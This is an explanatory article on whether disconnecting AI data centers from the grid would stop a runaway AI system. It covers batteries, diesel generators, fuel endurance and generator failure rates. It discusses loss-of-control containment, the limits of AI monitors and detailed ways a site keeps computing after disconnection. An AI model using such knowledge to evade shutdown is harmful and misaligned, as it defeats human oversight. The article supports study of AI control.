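# Backup generators, on-site fuel and private power plants as limits on halting AI data centers by cutting the grid

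## How a data center is powered, and the proposal to stop one by cutting its supply

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses computers and keeps them powered and cool. The largest artificial intelligence (AI) systems train and run in data centers, on clusters of tens of thousands of specialized chips working together. These chips need electricity to run, so people who worry about losing control of an AI system have long seen cutting its power as a last resort for stopping it.

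The usual proposal is grid disconnection, which means disconnecting a site from the utility so that no grid power reaches it. The aim is to halt the computing there, which disconnection may or may not do. Most large data centers keep batteries and diesel generators for grid failures, and a growing number draw on their own power plants. What happens after disconnection depends on that equipment and where it connects to the site's wiring.

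### From the substation to the rack

Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1*, a guide from the research firm SemiAnalysis, follow the electricity inward from the transmission line. Sites that need more than 100 megawatts usually sit near lines of 138, 230 or 345 kilovolts. High voltage saves energy, because a wire wastes power in proportion to the square of the current. Ten times the voltage delivers the same power with a tenth of the current, and so with a hundredth of the loss. It is also dangerous near people and equipment, so the site lowers it in stages:

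1. At a substation on the site, large transformers bring the line down to medium voltage, somewhere between 11 and 33 kilovolts.
2. Switchgear (metal cabinets full of breakers, meters and switches) spreads that power around the campus and interrupts any circuit where the current runs too high.
3. A second transformer, close to the computers, lowers the voltage to 415 volts.
4. An automatic transfer switch chooses between that transformer and a backup generator standing next to it.
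5. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which combines batteries with power electronics, carries the load for minutes while another source starts.
6. Overhead metal bars or heavy cables bring the power to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Inside, power supplies turn alternating current into direct current, and regulators reduce it to the very low voltage the chips use.

Cooling equipment branches off before the UPS in the simplest layout, so the batteries there carry the computers alone.

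On-site power means any source inside or beside the site that can supply it without the grid. Batteries are the source closest to the chips. They respond in less than 10 milliseconds and commonly hold enough energy to supply the site for five to ten minutes, while a generator needs about 60 seconds to start and reach full output. Some operators put the batteries in the racks. Meta's Open Compute Project rack design, for example, can hold a few minutes' worth of lithium-ion batteries and do without a central uninterruptible power supply (UPS).

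Backup generators connect one step further out, at the transfer switch. They are engines, usually diesel, that normally sit idle, and on big campuses each one can supply 2 to 3 megawatts. Sites usually store enough fuel to run them at full load for 24 to 48 hours, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues.

A primary on-site plant supplies the site every day, whether or not there is a grid connection. It usually connects further upstream, at the substation or the medium-voltage switchgear, where it can feed the whole campus. Engineers call this behind-the-meter power because it is on the customer's side of the utility meter. Some companies instead put the data center at an existing power plant and draw electricity directly from it, which is called co-location (not to be confused with "colocation", the renting out of rack space). Cutting the utility connection leaves a private plant attached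 to its load. The plant and load can keep running only if they are capable of island operation, which means working as a small separate grid that holds its own voltage and frequency.

Designers also duplicate much of this equipment. In the most common class of large facility, each rack has two independent feeds and can run on either one. The whole system is designed to keep the chips running through a fault anywhere upstream, including the loss of the grid.

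Data centers in Northern Virginia have switched to backup power on a large scale after grid faults, without anyone ordering it. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault on a 230-kilovolt line on July 10, 2024, after which about 1,500 megawatts of data center load left the grid as many facilities moved to their backup systems. In July 2026, a comparable fault in the same area removed more than 3,000 megawatts (one passage of the review gives about 3,800). Grid engineers treat these events as a reliability problem because a sudden loss of demand raises the voltage for everyone else. The events also matter for the shutdown proposal because, at the utility's meter, a site running on its own generators looks much like one that has shut down. The figures count only the load that left the grid, so they don't show whether every machine kept running,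 though backup systems are meant to ensure that.

### Megawatts, megawatt-hours and a 100 MW cluster

A megawatt (MW) measures the rate at which a site uses energy. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy a site uses in one hour at a rate of one megawatt. Confusing the two makes on-site power look far stronger or far weaker than it is.

A cluster that draws 100 MW in total, including cooling and losses, matches the average demand of about 82,000 American homes, at the 1.2 kilowatts per home that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues use. It consumes 100 MWh in an hour, 2,400 MWh in a day and 16,800 MWh in a week.

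Not all of a data center's power reaches the computers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the standard measure of overhead, is the energy the whole facility uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2, the range Mughees and colleagues assume, the computers in a 100 MW facility receive 83 to 91 MW. Power supplies in the racks then lose 4 to 6% and the voltage regulators 8 to 12%, which leaves about 69 to 80 MW for the chips, minus a little for fans and network switches. A backup source therefore has to supply more power than the chips use, including power for cooling, because the servers can't run for long without it.

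A supply of 83 to 91 MW would run roughly 70,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, based on the 25.9 MW that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give for a cluster of 20,840. Nvidia's recent Vera Rubin racks draw 190 to 230 kilowatts each and hold 72 chips, so the same power would supply between about 360 and 480 racks, or 26,000 to 34,000 much faster chips. A data center of this size is no longer unusually large. Single developments now approach a gigawatt (1,000 MW), and most of the figures here would be ten times larger for them.

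Five to ten minutes of battery power for the site's computers is roughly 7 to 15 MWh. Supplying the site's full 100 MW takes 34 diesel generators of 3 MW each, not counting spares. One to two days of fuel for them would generate about 2,400 to 4,800 MWh of electricity, a few hundred times the usable energy in the batteries.

Endurance is the time a site can run at a stated load on the energy it holds, without deliveries:

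endurance in hours = stored energy in MWh ÷ load in MW

How long the cluster can run depends on its load as much as on its stored energy. With 2,400 MWh in its tanks, it runs for 24 hours at 100 MW, or roughly 48 hours if the operator switches half of it off. The formula also assumes that the source can deliver enough power for the load. A 30 MW plant with a month of fuel cannot power the full cluster, but it can power 30% of it for a month.

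### The case for cutting the power

The idea of stopping a thinking machine by cutting its power is much older than AI data centers. In his 1951 radio lecture "Can Digital Computers Think?", Alan Turing said that even if people could keep such machines subservient by turning off the power at the right moments, we would still feel humbled. In 2016, Barack Obama joked that somebody should stay close to the power cord.

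In April 2023, Tucker Carlson asked Elon Musk on Fox News about people who wanted to blow up server farms. Halon (2023), in *Elon Musk warns of AI's impact on elections, calls for US oversight*, reports Musk's answer that it might be wise for the government to have a contingency plan to shut off power to such centers, since "you don't have to blow it up, you can just cut the power." In the longer transcript in The Daily Wire's *Musk*, he reasons that really powerful AI would need something like 100,000 powerful computers working together, not a laptop or a phone. Few places could hold that many, he says, and their heat would be visible from space. (If "computers" means H100 chips, the site would need about 124 MW for computing alone, slightly more than the 100 MW cluster.) He would cut the power once people had lost control and the normal ways of shutting down had failed, for example because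 the administrator passwords had stopped working. He admitted that he had no precise threshold, and he also mentioned cutting the site's network connection.

The Daily Wire summarized this as a plan to shut down the power grid in the areas that house such servers, which would also black out the neighbors. Musk himself mentioned only cutting power to the data centers, which means disconnecting individual customers.

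In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) builds that difference into a framework for responding after an AI system has begun to operate outside anyone's control, in cases where regaining control is extremely costly but still possible. The first task is containment, which targets what the system needs to survive and operate. He lists five of these "survival dependencies", ordered roughly from least to most collateral damage: data centers, networks, autonomous robots, production, and power generation and distribution. He sorts containment measures into three classes by the severity of the incident. The right-hand column below applies them to electricity.

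| Class | What the incident justifies | The matching power cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local measures that reach one facility at most | Disconnecting the 100 MW cluster |
| 1 | Real restrictions on critical infrastructure, such as shutting down particular clusters, cloud regions or networks | Disconnecting many sites |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Blacking out whole regions |

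Gruetzemacher calls the boundaries grey, and a government order to disconnect one unwilling operator probably belongs between Class 0 and Class 1. A Class 2 shutdown, the top of the scale, would probably affect billions of people through lost medical care, food and water, and he reserves it for the imminent disempowerment of humanity. A targeted cut is attractive largely because this alternative is so terrible. But if disconnecting one site fails because it has generators, blacking out the surrounding region does not help much, since homes and shops would lose power at once and the data center would be among the last places to lose it.

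Cutting the power contains the threat but does not remove it, because a model stored on disk is still there when the electricity returns. Gruetzemacher suggests that authorities might disable the networks before restoring power. Class 1 measures also assume that the system depends on infrastructure that authorities can reach and control, and he wants them to check that assumption. He worries about an AI that has spread to consumer devices, but a private power supply is a more ordinary way for the assumption to fail. He would also like all large-scale generation and distribution to keep a physical means of rapid shutdown that humans control and nobody could bypass by cyber means alone. Read literally, that covers a private gas plant, though it is less obvious that it covers a row of 3 MW diesel generators.

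In *Ulrik Horn's Shortform*, on the discussion site LessWrong, Horn writes as a grid specialist and calls electricity regulation a neglected opportunity for AI safety policy. He notes that the sector is heavily regulated, has close ties to national security and already has "kill switches" installed. He thinks governments could plausibly require such a switch for data centers on grounds of grid health alone, with far less public attention than an AI law attracts. The Virginia events make the grid-health motive believable but also show its limit. A grid operator short of power only needs the load to leave the grid, and has no reason to stop a data center from computing on diesel, as a shutdown would have to.

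Still, cutting the supply has real appeal as a way to stop a data center. A 100 MW site is hard to hide. SemiAnalysis estimates the capacity of individual buildings from permits and utility filings, and uses the number of generators in the yard as a rough guide, though those generators also let the site run without the utility. The site is also hard to move, because its high-voltage transformers are generally custom-made and tend to take more than a year to arrive. Its grid power comes through a connection that a regulated company controls from outside, with equipment that works regardless of what the software in the data center does.

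Cutting the power works without the AI system's obedience, an advantage that looks more valuable when compared with software controls. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, published by Axios in September 2026, describes OpenAI's new procedure, in which an AI monitor alerts staff to dangerous behavior by an agent and the staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. When Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, the monitor missed half of them in all ten trials and caught only eight in every trial. Cutting the power does not fix poor detection, since somebody still has to notice the problem and decide to act. Axios also raises the objection that strong AI systems run across many machines and "there's no single plug to pull." This is true of a system spread over several sites, since disconnecting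 one would leave the rest running.

However, even a system confined to a single site has more than one source of power, and the utility controls only one of them. The others differ in how long they can run, which may be minutes, days, or as long as a pipeline keeps flowing. They also differ in how much of the load they carry. For example, 30 MW of private generation leaves a 100 MW cluster severely limited but still running. It also matters what each source needs from outside, such as fuel trucks, gas pressure, cooling water or the grid itself, and who can turn it off, and by what legal right, if the operator will not.

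## Batteries and the first minutes without the grid

Most data center batteries are small because they only have to power the computers until the generators start. Some AI sites have also installed much larger batteries, mainly to smooth out the uneven power demand of AI training, and these could in principle keep a cluster running for hours.

### The first minute

A typical UPS has a converter that turns alternating current into direct current, a battery, and a second converter that turns it back. Its controls monitor the incoming voltage and react to a drop without detecting its cause. If a utility deliberately disconnected a site, the UPS would therefore respond as it would to a voltage drop caused by lightning.

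In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, describes what happens when a data center loses grid power. An electronic switch operates within a fraction of one 17-millisecond cycle of the alternating current. The battery takes over the load, the generators receive a signal to start, and the computing continues without interruption.

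If the grid voltage recovers, an ordinary battery UPS soon returns the load to the grid. After a disconnection the voltage stays at zero, so the battery has to carry the load until the diesel generators reach full output, about 60 seconds later. Where several generators feed one circuit, their controls first synchronize their voltage, frequency and wave timing, because connecting generators out of step can damage them. The transfer switch then moves the building from the utility line to the generators, and the UPS begins to recharge its battery. In the simplest layout the batteries do not power the cooling, so heat builds up in the halls until the transfer.

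Some sites use a rotary UPS, which stores energy in a heavy flywheel. The flywheel keeps a generator turning long enough for a diesel engine to start and connect through a clutch. Staff usually have to return such a site to the grid by hand, even when the disturbance lasted only milliseconds.

### Sites that have left the grid on their own

Events in Northern Virginia tested this sequence on a larger scale than any planned exercise would. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, investigated the event of July 10, 2024. According to its *Incident Review*, a device that protects against lightning failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment tried several times to switch the line back on, a standard practice because many faults clear by themselves. This fault persisted, so the area had six short circuits in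 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but each time the local voltage fell to between 25 and 40% of normal.

About 1,500 MW of data center load left the grid, and NERC found that the data centers' own controls, not utility equipment, had disconnected all of it. Many sites count voltage dips and, typically after three within a minute, switch to backup power until someone reconnects them manually. About 1,260 MW disconnected at the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours. Batteries that hold five or ten minutes of energy could not have lasted that long, so generators must have supplied whatever kept running.

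NERC says only that the event occurred in the Eastern Interconnection, the shared grid of eastern North America. The grid operator PJM places it in the territory of Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest utility. The number of sites is less certain. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* gives 60, while Blunt and Hiller (2026), in *A New Threat to Power Grids*, give about 70. Blunt and Hiller also describe a second event in February 2025, when roughly 40 data centers switched over at once. PJM puts that event at about 1,500 MW as well, but NERC's chief engineer gave a figure of 1,800 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

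The event on July 22, 2026 was the largest PJM has experienced. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives PJM's account and preliminary findings from Dominion. At 7:56 a.m. a conductor pulled loose on another 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let a fitting overheat. Dominion logged the loss of 2,970 MW of load 24 seconds after the line first opened. That loss raised the voltage across the area, which pushed a second group of data centers, with 1,099 MW of load, onto backup power about a minute later.

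Those two figures add up to 4,069 MW, more than the drop that either company measured. Demand across PJM fell by 3,779 MW, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, while Dominion's load fell by 3,869 MW. Some of the first group may have returned to the grid before the second left it, but neither company explains the gap. PJM's rounded figure of about 3,800 MW is the best single estimate and replaces the "more than 3,000 MW" in early reports. It equals the demand of 38 clusters of 100 MW each.

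Dominion's customers returned to the grid within 30 minutes. In the 2024 and 2026 events, a healthy grid was available again almost immediately, so these events tested the switch to backup power and, at most, the first few hours on generators. They are good evidence that cutting the utility connection would not halt most large sites within minutes, but much weaker evidence about the following days.

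Grid operators now want data centers to stay connected through brief voltage dips, an ability called ride-through. *Enhancing Data Center Low-Voltage Ride-Through* (Xie, Cui and Wierman, 2025) explains that manufacturers build UPS systems to standards that protect the computers, and that until recently most grid operators required nothing more. Texas has had ride-through requirements since August 1, 2026, and PJM expects NERC to add minimum requirements to its standards in 2027. Such rules would prevent many accidental disconnections, but they would leave the backup equipment in place, so a compliant site would still switch to its batteries when the utility disconnected it permanently.

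The rules could also help authorities by giving them better information. Savalia notes that NERC has asked grid planners to collect the UPS settings and reconnection times of large computing sites. A planner with those records would at least know how a particular site should respond to losing the grid.

### How long a battery lasts

Only a battery's usable energy counts toward its endurance. This is less than the figure on the nameplate, because the converters lose some of it and the cells hold less as they age. Carrying the full 100 MW for five minutes takes:

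100 MW × 5/60 hours = 8.3 MWh

Four hours takes 400 MWh, or 48 times as much.

A UPS can typically supply power for five minutes, according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey (2025) in *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale*. If a generator takes one minute to start, it uses about a fifth of that time, which leaves time for a second attempt if the first fails. Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* that the UPS in a traditional data center operates for only a few seconds before generators take over. They presumably mean how long the batteries normally have to work, since their charge lasts longer.

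If no generator starts, the operator can make the battery last longer by reducing the load, but slowing the chips adds little time. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta site with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, where software can lower the chips' power limits within seconds. In one test, the software reduced the limits for low-priority jobs to the minimum Meta allows, and the average power of the servers running those jobs fell by only about 7%. A 7% saving across the whole site would extend five minutes of battery time to about five minutes and 20 seconds, while switching off half the load would extend it to ten minutes.

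On-site storage comes in three main forms, which differ greatly in size and purpose:

| Storage | Size of one unit or installation | Typical endurance | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central UPS | 2 to 5 MW | About 5 minutes | Carrying the computers until generators start |
| Batteries in the rack | 3 to 4 kW in NERC's examples, tens of kW in newer designs | Up to a few minutes | The same, and increasingly smoothing the load of each rack |
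| Container-scale batteries | Megawatts to hundreds of megawatts | 2 to 4 hours | Smoothing the load of a whole site and covering peaks in grid demand |

The 100 MW cluster would need 17 to 46 central units, not counting spares, to carry the 83 to 91 MW that its computers use. It would need roughly 21,000 to 30,000 rack batteries of the size NERC gives to carry the same load.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate from the investment bank Lazard that a 100 MW container-scale battery costs $38 million to $80 million if it lasts two hours, and $76 million to $157 million if it lasts four. That is expensive for protection that diesel generators already provide, but little compared with the price of the chips.

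### The swings of AI training

AI companies buy these batteries mainly because training makes a site's power demand rise and fall abruptly. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips work on the same step at the same time, then exchange results before starting the next. They draw close to full power while calculating and much less while communicating, so the whole site's demand rises and falls with each step.

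The swings last from milliseconds within a step to a few seconds when a network problem delays the exchange. When a run ends and no other job is ready, the load can drop and stay down. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues quote Meta's engineers, who saw sudden changes of tens of megawatts while training on a cluster of 24,000 H100 chips with only about 30 MW of computing equipment. They also reproduce a Google comparison in which the load fluctuates by about 15 MW at an AI data center and 1.5 MW at a cloud data center. The cloud load varies less because customers run unrelated jobs, whose ups and downs mostly cancel out.

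One remedy is to waste electricity on purpose. Ardestani and colleagues run filler calculations on each chip's spare capacity and reduce them when the real work needs that capacity. The filler draws up to about 800 watts per chip and slows training by less than 3%. Running it at full strength on all 83,000 chips would consume about 66 MW.

Storage can smooth the load without that waste. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) combines filters and batteries in the rack and requires no changes to the training software. However, the prototype handles 10 kilowatts, about a twentieth of what an Nvidia Vera Rubin rack draws. Container-scale batteries do the same for a whole site. xAI, for example, chose Tesla's Megapacks for its Colossus cluster in Memphis. Tesla presents them as an addition to the UPS and generators and does not claim they replace either.

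Faster grid connection is another incentive to install batteries, and it could matter more for how long a site can run without the grid. Utilities often lack capacity for only a few dozen hours a year, and may connect a large customer sooner if it promises to draw less power from the grid during those hours. A battery lets the data center do this and keep computing. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think this would take about four hours of storage, or 400 MWh for the 100 MW cluster. Grid policy could therefore give AI sites hours of battery power even if they never planned for a shutdown.

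Such a battery would often be less than full. It needs spare capacity to absorb power when smoothing swings, and it would be partly empty after covering a peak in grid demand. At half charge, the four-hour battery would run the cluster for two hours.

### Running on batteries alone

To replace the grid, a battery must supply energy, set the frequency of the alternating current (60 cycles a second in North America) and hold its voltage steady. Most large batteries and solar farms connect through grid-following inverters, which measure the grid's voltage wave and push current in step with it. These inverters normally shut down when the grid is lost, because they have no wave to follow. A grid-forming inverter creates the wave itself. A battery UPS already does this for the few megawatts of computers it supplies, and a large grid-forming battery could do it for the whole site, including the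 cooling.

Several grid-forming units also have to share the load. The usual method is droop control, in which each unit lowers its frequency slightly as its output rises:

frequency = set frequency − K × (power output − set power)

K is a small constant that determines how far the frequency falls. If one of two identical units takes on more than its share of the load, its frequency drops a little below the other's, its wave starts to lag, and it delivers less power. The other unit picks up the difference until both run at the same frequency with equal loads. They need no communication link to do this. A similar rule adjusts each unit's voltage according to its reactive power, the part of the flow that supports voltage without delivering energy.

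Abudyak, Alizadeh and Sun (2026), in *Mitigating Data Centers Load Risks and Enabling Grid Support Functions*, tested this arrangement in a computer simulation. They connected eight 5 MW grid-forming batteries to a data center with a 6 MW load and disconnected it from the grid 10.5 seconds into the run. The batteries moved the site into island operation and kept its voltage and frequency within limits. The only disturbance was a small power spike lasting microseconds.

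The test was easy because the batteries could deliver nearly seven times the power the load required. Matching that ratio at the 100 MW cluster would take about 670 MW of batteries. The model also left out the UPS systems, and Abudyak and colleagues warn that measurement noise and communication delays could affect the result in practice. They tested the handover but did not measure how long the batteries would last. The simulation makes a battery-powered island plausible at 6% of the cluster's load, but it does not show that one would work at full size during a training run.

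A data center cut off from the public grid would have to absorb the swings in power demand from AI training without help from the grid's many large generators. These swings already appear to strain equipment in normal service. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026), an August report for Bloomberg, draws on interviews with more than three dozen power experts. The Uptime Institute, which advises the industry on reliability, and others who work with operators said that some operators have had to replace the batteries that smooth these swings after months or even weeks. Several people said that cranks had broken off small gas engines that power data centers. The head of a hydrogen company said that turbines had cracked at smaller sites in Britain.

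Malik also reports cracked turbines at Colossus, but the claim comes from one unnamed person, and SpaceX, xAI's parent company, did not respond to requests for comment. Several of the named experts sell equipment that would reduce the problem, and the article gives no failure rates. Still, so many people describe similar damage that the problem is probably real, though its extent is unclear.

A worn battery that has lost 30% of its capacity runs the same load for 30% less time. Wear also raises the chance that a site would stop by accident after losing the grid, but an authority could not plan a shutdown around a generator failing to start. The UPS can tolerate more wear because it only has to power the computers until the diesel generators take over. A five-minute battery at half its original capacity would still hold enough energy for that.

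## Diesel generators and the hours or days of fuel behind them

About a minute after a site loses grid power, diesel generators take over from its batteries. They can run until they break down or use up their fuel, and trucks can refill the tanks while they run. Huang, Deb and Zareipour (2026), in *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability*, call diesel the industry baseline for backup because the technology is mature, the fuel holds a lot of energy in a small volume and the engines start fast.

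Challa and Jhala (2026) explain in *Impact of Grid-Interactive Data Center Microgrids on Grid Reliability* that backup generators normally have to power a site only until utility service returns. After a deliberate disconnection, service would not return, so the generators might have to run far longer than most ever have. Virginia's legislative audit commission found that data center generators rarely run for long periods (WHRO, 2024).

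### The number of generators

The 100 MW cluster needs 34 generators of 3 MW, not counting spares. Engineers call the number of units a site needs N, and a design with one spare N+1. The Uptime Institute (2020) sorts data centers into four tiers by how much spare equipment they have. Tier I has none and Tier II has some. Tier III requires N+1 for every component and path, so that staff can take any one out of service while the computers keep running, and Tier IV must also tolerate faults.

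A single spare for the whole site would bring the total to 35 generators. The total would be higher if each part of the campus had its own spare. For example, one spare for every four working generators would bring it to 43.

A manufacturer may rate the same engine at a lower output for continuous running than for occasional standby use. Caterpillar's *Application of Cat® Generator Sets* (2013) mentions a limit of 200 hours a year, a little over eight days, in the international standard for generator ratings. The Uptime Institute's rule for Tiers III and IV is stricter and requires generators that can carry the N load with no limit on consecutive hours. If a 3 MW engine could deliver only 2.7 MW on those terms, the cluster would need 38 of them before spares.

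Cummins' *Data Center Continuous Ratings* explains that manufacturers certify this unlimited-duration capacity themselves. It adds that using the international standard's own continuous rating would probably leave a data center with oversized generators. Both companies sell generators, so they have an interest in how buyers read the rule. But a site that meets the rule has engines meant to run for as long as someone supplies them with fuel.

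### How much fuel a site holds

The Uptime Institute requires at least 12 hours of fuel for all four of its tiers. A panel of 29 data center owners voted for that minimum around 2010, according to Mission Critical's *The Uptime Institute's Owners Advisory Committee Provides First Recommended Enhancements*. Many operators store much more. Microsoft's *Datacenter fuel safety and sustainability fact sheet* (2022) reports up to 48 hours of fuel, and Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026) describes many sites with 48 or 72 hours. A Georgia state guideline, GEFA's *Fuel Storage Tank Program*, treats 72 hours as a reasonable maximum for most facilities.

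To turn hours into gallons, engineers use a rule of thumb. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *The nine major steps of designing generator fuel systems* gives it as 7 gallons an hour for every 100 kilowatts of generator rating, which is 0.07 gallons per kilowatt-hour. Enchanted Rock's *Refueling Diesel* uses a slightly higher figure, about 73 gallons per MWh. The rule also fits the energy content of the fuel. A gallon of diesel holds about 40 kilowatt-hours of heat, so an engine that makes one kilowatt-hour of electricity from 0.07 gallons is about 35% efficient, which is plausible for a large diesel. For the cluster, the rule gives:

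100,000 kW × 0.07 gallons per kWh × 24 hours = 168,000 gallons a day

A large American road tanker carries roughly 8,000 to 9,000 gallons, so the cluster would need about 20 loads a day, or one every 72 minutes. At Enchanted Rock's rate, it would burn about 175,000 gallons a day and need one more daily load. A 1 GW site would need 334 generators and 1.68 million gallons a day, which is about 200 tanker loads, or one every seven minutes.

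| Fuel held, in hours at full load | 100 MW | 1 GW | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 84,000 gallons | 840,000 gallons | Mission Critical, for the Uptime Institute's minimum |
| 24 | 168,000 gallons | 1.68 million gallons | Consulting-Specifying Engineer, as a typical lower limit for data centers |
| 48 | 336,000 gallons | 3.36 million gallons | Microsoft, as its upper limit |
| 72 | 504,000 gallons | 5.04 million gallons | Uptime Institute, for the best-stocked sites |

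These volumes are easier to store when the site spreads them over many tanks. A 3 MW generator burns 210 gallons an hour, so it needs about 5,000 gallons for 24 hours, which fits in a tank beneath or beside the engine. *Synthetic Minor Operating Permit* (2025), from Alabama's environmental regulator, ADEM, covers a data center engine of more than 3,000 horsepower with its own diesel tank.

A site can use only part of its tanks' nominal capacity, as little as 80% according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer. At 80%, 24 hours of fuel for the cluster requires about 210,000 gallons of tank capacity. The tanks may also not be full. Diesel prices in the United States had risen by up to 40% by April 2026 because of the fighting in the Middle East, and the Uptime Institute noted that operators on stable grids could temporarily lower their minimum stocks to avoid buying at those prices. To know how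 long a site could last, an authority would need a recent reading of its tanks as well as its permit.

Some operators are replacing diesel, but so far this has barely changed how long their backup power lasts. Meta has switched its data center in Clonee, Ireland, to hydrotreated vegetable oil, a renewable fuel that works in diesel engines. Huang and colleagues also describe a 2023 test in which Microsoft powered a data center for 48 hours from hydrogen fuel cells. The system delivered 1.5 MW, or 1.5% of the cluster's power draw.

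### Making the fuel last

An operator who expects no more deliveries can switch off most of the computers to stretch the fuel. The 168,000 gallons that last one day at 100 MW hold enough energy to supply 10 MW for ten days. A store sized for 48 hours at 100 MW would last twenty days at 10 MW.

The operator also has to switch off engines, because a diesel burns fuel just to keep turning. Suppose that this takes a tenth of its full-load consumption and that the rest rises in proportion to output. If all 34 generators stayed on to supply 10 MW, each would run at about 10% of capacity and the fuel would last a little over five days. With four generators at 83% of capacity, it would last 9.8 days. Running a fifth as a spare would shorten that by about a third of a day and lower each engine's load to 67%, within the 50 to 80% range that engineers usually recommend.

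If every generator has its own tank, the four that are running have only about 28 hours of fuel at this load, and most of the site's fuel is in the tanks of generators that are off. The operator can run the generators in turn, four at a time, if they share a common circuit. If each one feeds only its own hall, the operator has to move either the fuel or the computing. Moving the computing may be easier, since software can restart a job in another hall, but that hall needs working cooling, network and storage equipment.

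Those services also keep drawing power when most of the chips are off. Suppose the full cluster's computers use 87 MW and everything else uses 13 MW, half of which the operator cannot turn down. Cutting the computers' power use to a tenth would reduce the site's load to about 16 MW, and the 24-hour fuel store would last a little over six days. The site would still be running the equivalent of about 7,000 H100 chips, too few for the training run the cluster was built for but enough to keep many copies of a finished model working.

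### How often the generators fail

Stored fuel is useless if the engines break down first. The best evidence on this comes from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), which studied backup power for military bases. Marqusee, Ericson and Jenket (2020), in *Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability and Installation Energy Security*, calculate the chance that a single generator is still running t hours after the grid fails:

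chance of survival = A × (1 − F) × e^(−t/M)

A is the chance that the generator is in working order when the outage begins, F is the chance that it fails to start, and M is the average running time before a breakdown. The last term is accurate only if a breakdown is equally likely in every hour of running. In an outage of a few hours, A and F can matter as much as M, but over days or weeks the chance that the generator lasts through the outage depends almost entirely on M.

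Marqusee and colleagues took their values for well-maintained generators from the maintenance logs of 239 machines of up to 2 MW. The machines ran for an average of 1,662 hours before a breakdown, and about one start in 770 failed. The start-failure rate is rough because the logs recorded the number of attempted starts for only 35 machines. In *Distributed Energy Resource (DER) Reliability for Backup Electric Power Systems*, Marqusee and Stringer (2023) later recommended more cautious values of 1,100 hours between breakdowns and about one failed start in 100 for generators of up to 4 MW.

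The table applies both sets of values to the cluster, assuming 35 generators of 3 MW and no repairs.

| Time without the grid | One generator still running (2020 values) | One generator still running (2023 values) | Average capacity left from 35 generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 98% | 96% | 101 to 103 MW |
| 2 days | 97% | 94% | 99 to 102 MW |
| 1 week | 90% | 85% | 89 to 95 MW |
| 2 weeks | 82% | 73% | 76 to 86 MW |

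Generator breakdowns would shrink the cluster gradually. After two weeks it would probably still have more than three-quarters of its power, if fuel kept arriving.

A single spare gives a fleet this large limited protection. With the 2023 values, the chance that at least 34 of the 35 generators are still running after two days is only about 40%, and with the 2020 values it is about 72%. NREL's model bases did much better with one spare. The largest, whose load peaked at 20 MW, had to shed less than 2% of its load even after two weeks. This is mainly because the load on a base varies with the time of day and the season. For over 80% of the year, the 10 MW base had at least five more generators than it needed. A cluster in the middle of a training run draws close to its maximum power much of the time, so it has far less spare capacity. But if one generator too many fails, the cluster loses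 only 3 MW, and the operator can make up for that by switching off some racks.

Poorly maintained generators fail much sooner. In a survey of 147 badly maintained generators in Hong Kong, the average running time before a breakdown was 61 hours. At that rate, one in five would stop within 12 hours of losing the grid, and half within two days. The generators at American nuclear plants averaged 636 hours, but most of them are much larger, and Marqusee and colleagues could not tell whether size or maintenance explained the difference. An operator with billions of dollars' worth of chips has a strong reason to maintain its generators, but outsiders can't assume that it does.

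NREL assumes that nobody repairs a broken generator, which fits a hurricane better than a shutdown. The average repair takes 37 hours, including the wait for parts and technicians, and Marqusee and Stringer expect it to take much longer in a "black sky" event, when a whole region has lost power. After a targeted disconnection, one site would be off the grid while everything around it worked normally. If technicians could still reach the site, about one of the 35 generators would be under repair at any time, and the fleet could carry nearly the full load as long as fuel kept arriving.

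The formula also treats each breakdown as independent of the others. Floods and fuel shortages can stop many generators at once, but the NREL estimates leave out both. Mission Critical's *Generator Fuel Systems Affect Uptime* quotes the head of a fuel-system company, who reports often seeing Tier III data centers with fuel systems that meet only Tier I or II.

### Three long outages

When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, the domain-name company DirectNIC kept its servers online from a downtown office tower. A few employees stayed in the building, maintained the diesel generator and brought in more fuel. One of them, Michael Barnett, wrote a widely read blog about it. Without them the site would have lost power, since almost everyone else had left the city.

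Flooding from Hurricane Sandy shut down several New York data centers in October 2012 while their tanks still held fuel. In one Lower Manhattan building, it knocked out the basement pumps that fed generators on the upper floors. Staff from the hosting company Peer 1 and its customers Squarespace and Fog Creek Software kept the site running by carrying buckets of diesel up 17 flights of stairs. Carrying fuel by hand would not work for a 100 MW cluster, which would need 1,400 five-gallon buckets an hour.

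The blackout of April 28, 2025 cut power to nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal shortly after midday. Most data centers there kept running on their generators. The grid operators had restored almost all supply by the next morning, so a site with 24 hours of fuel could have kept running without a delivery.

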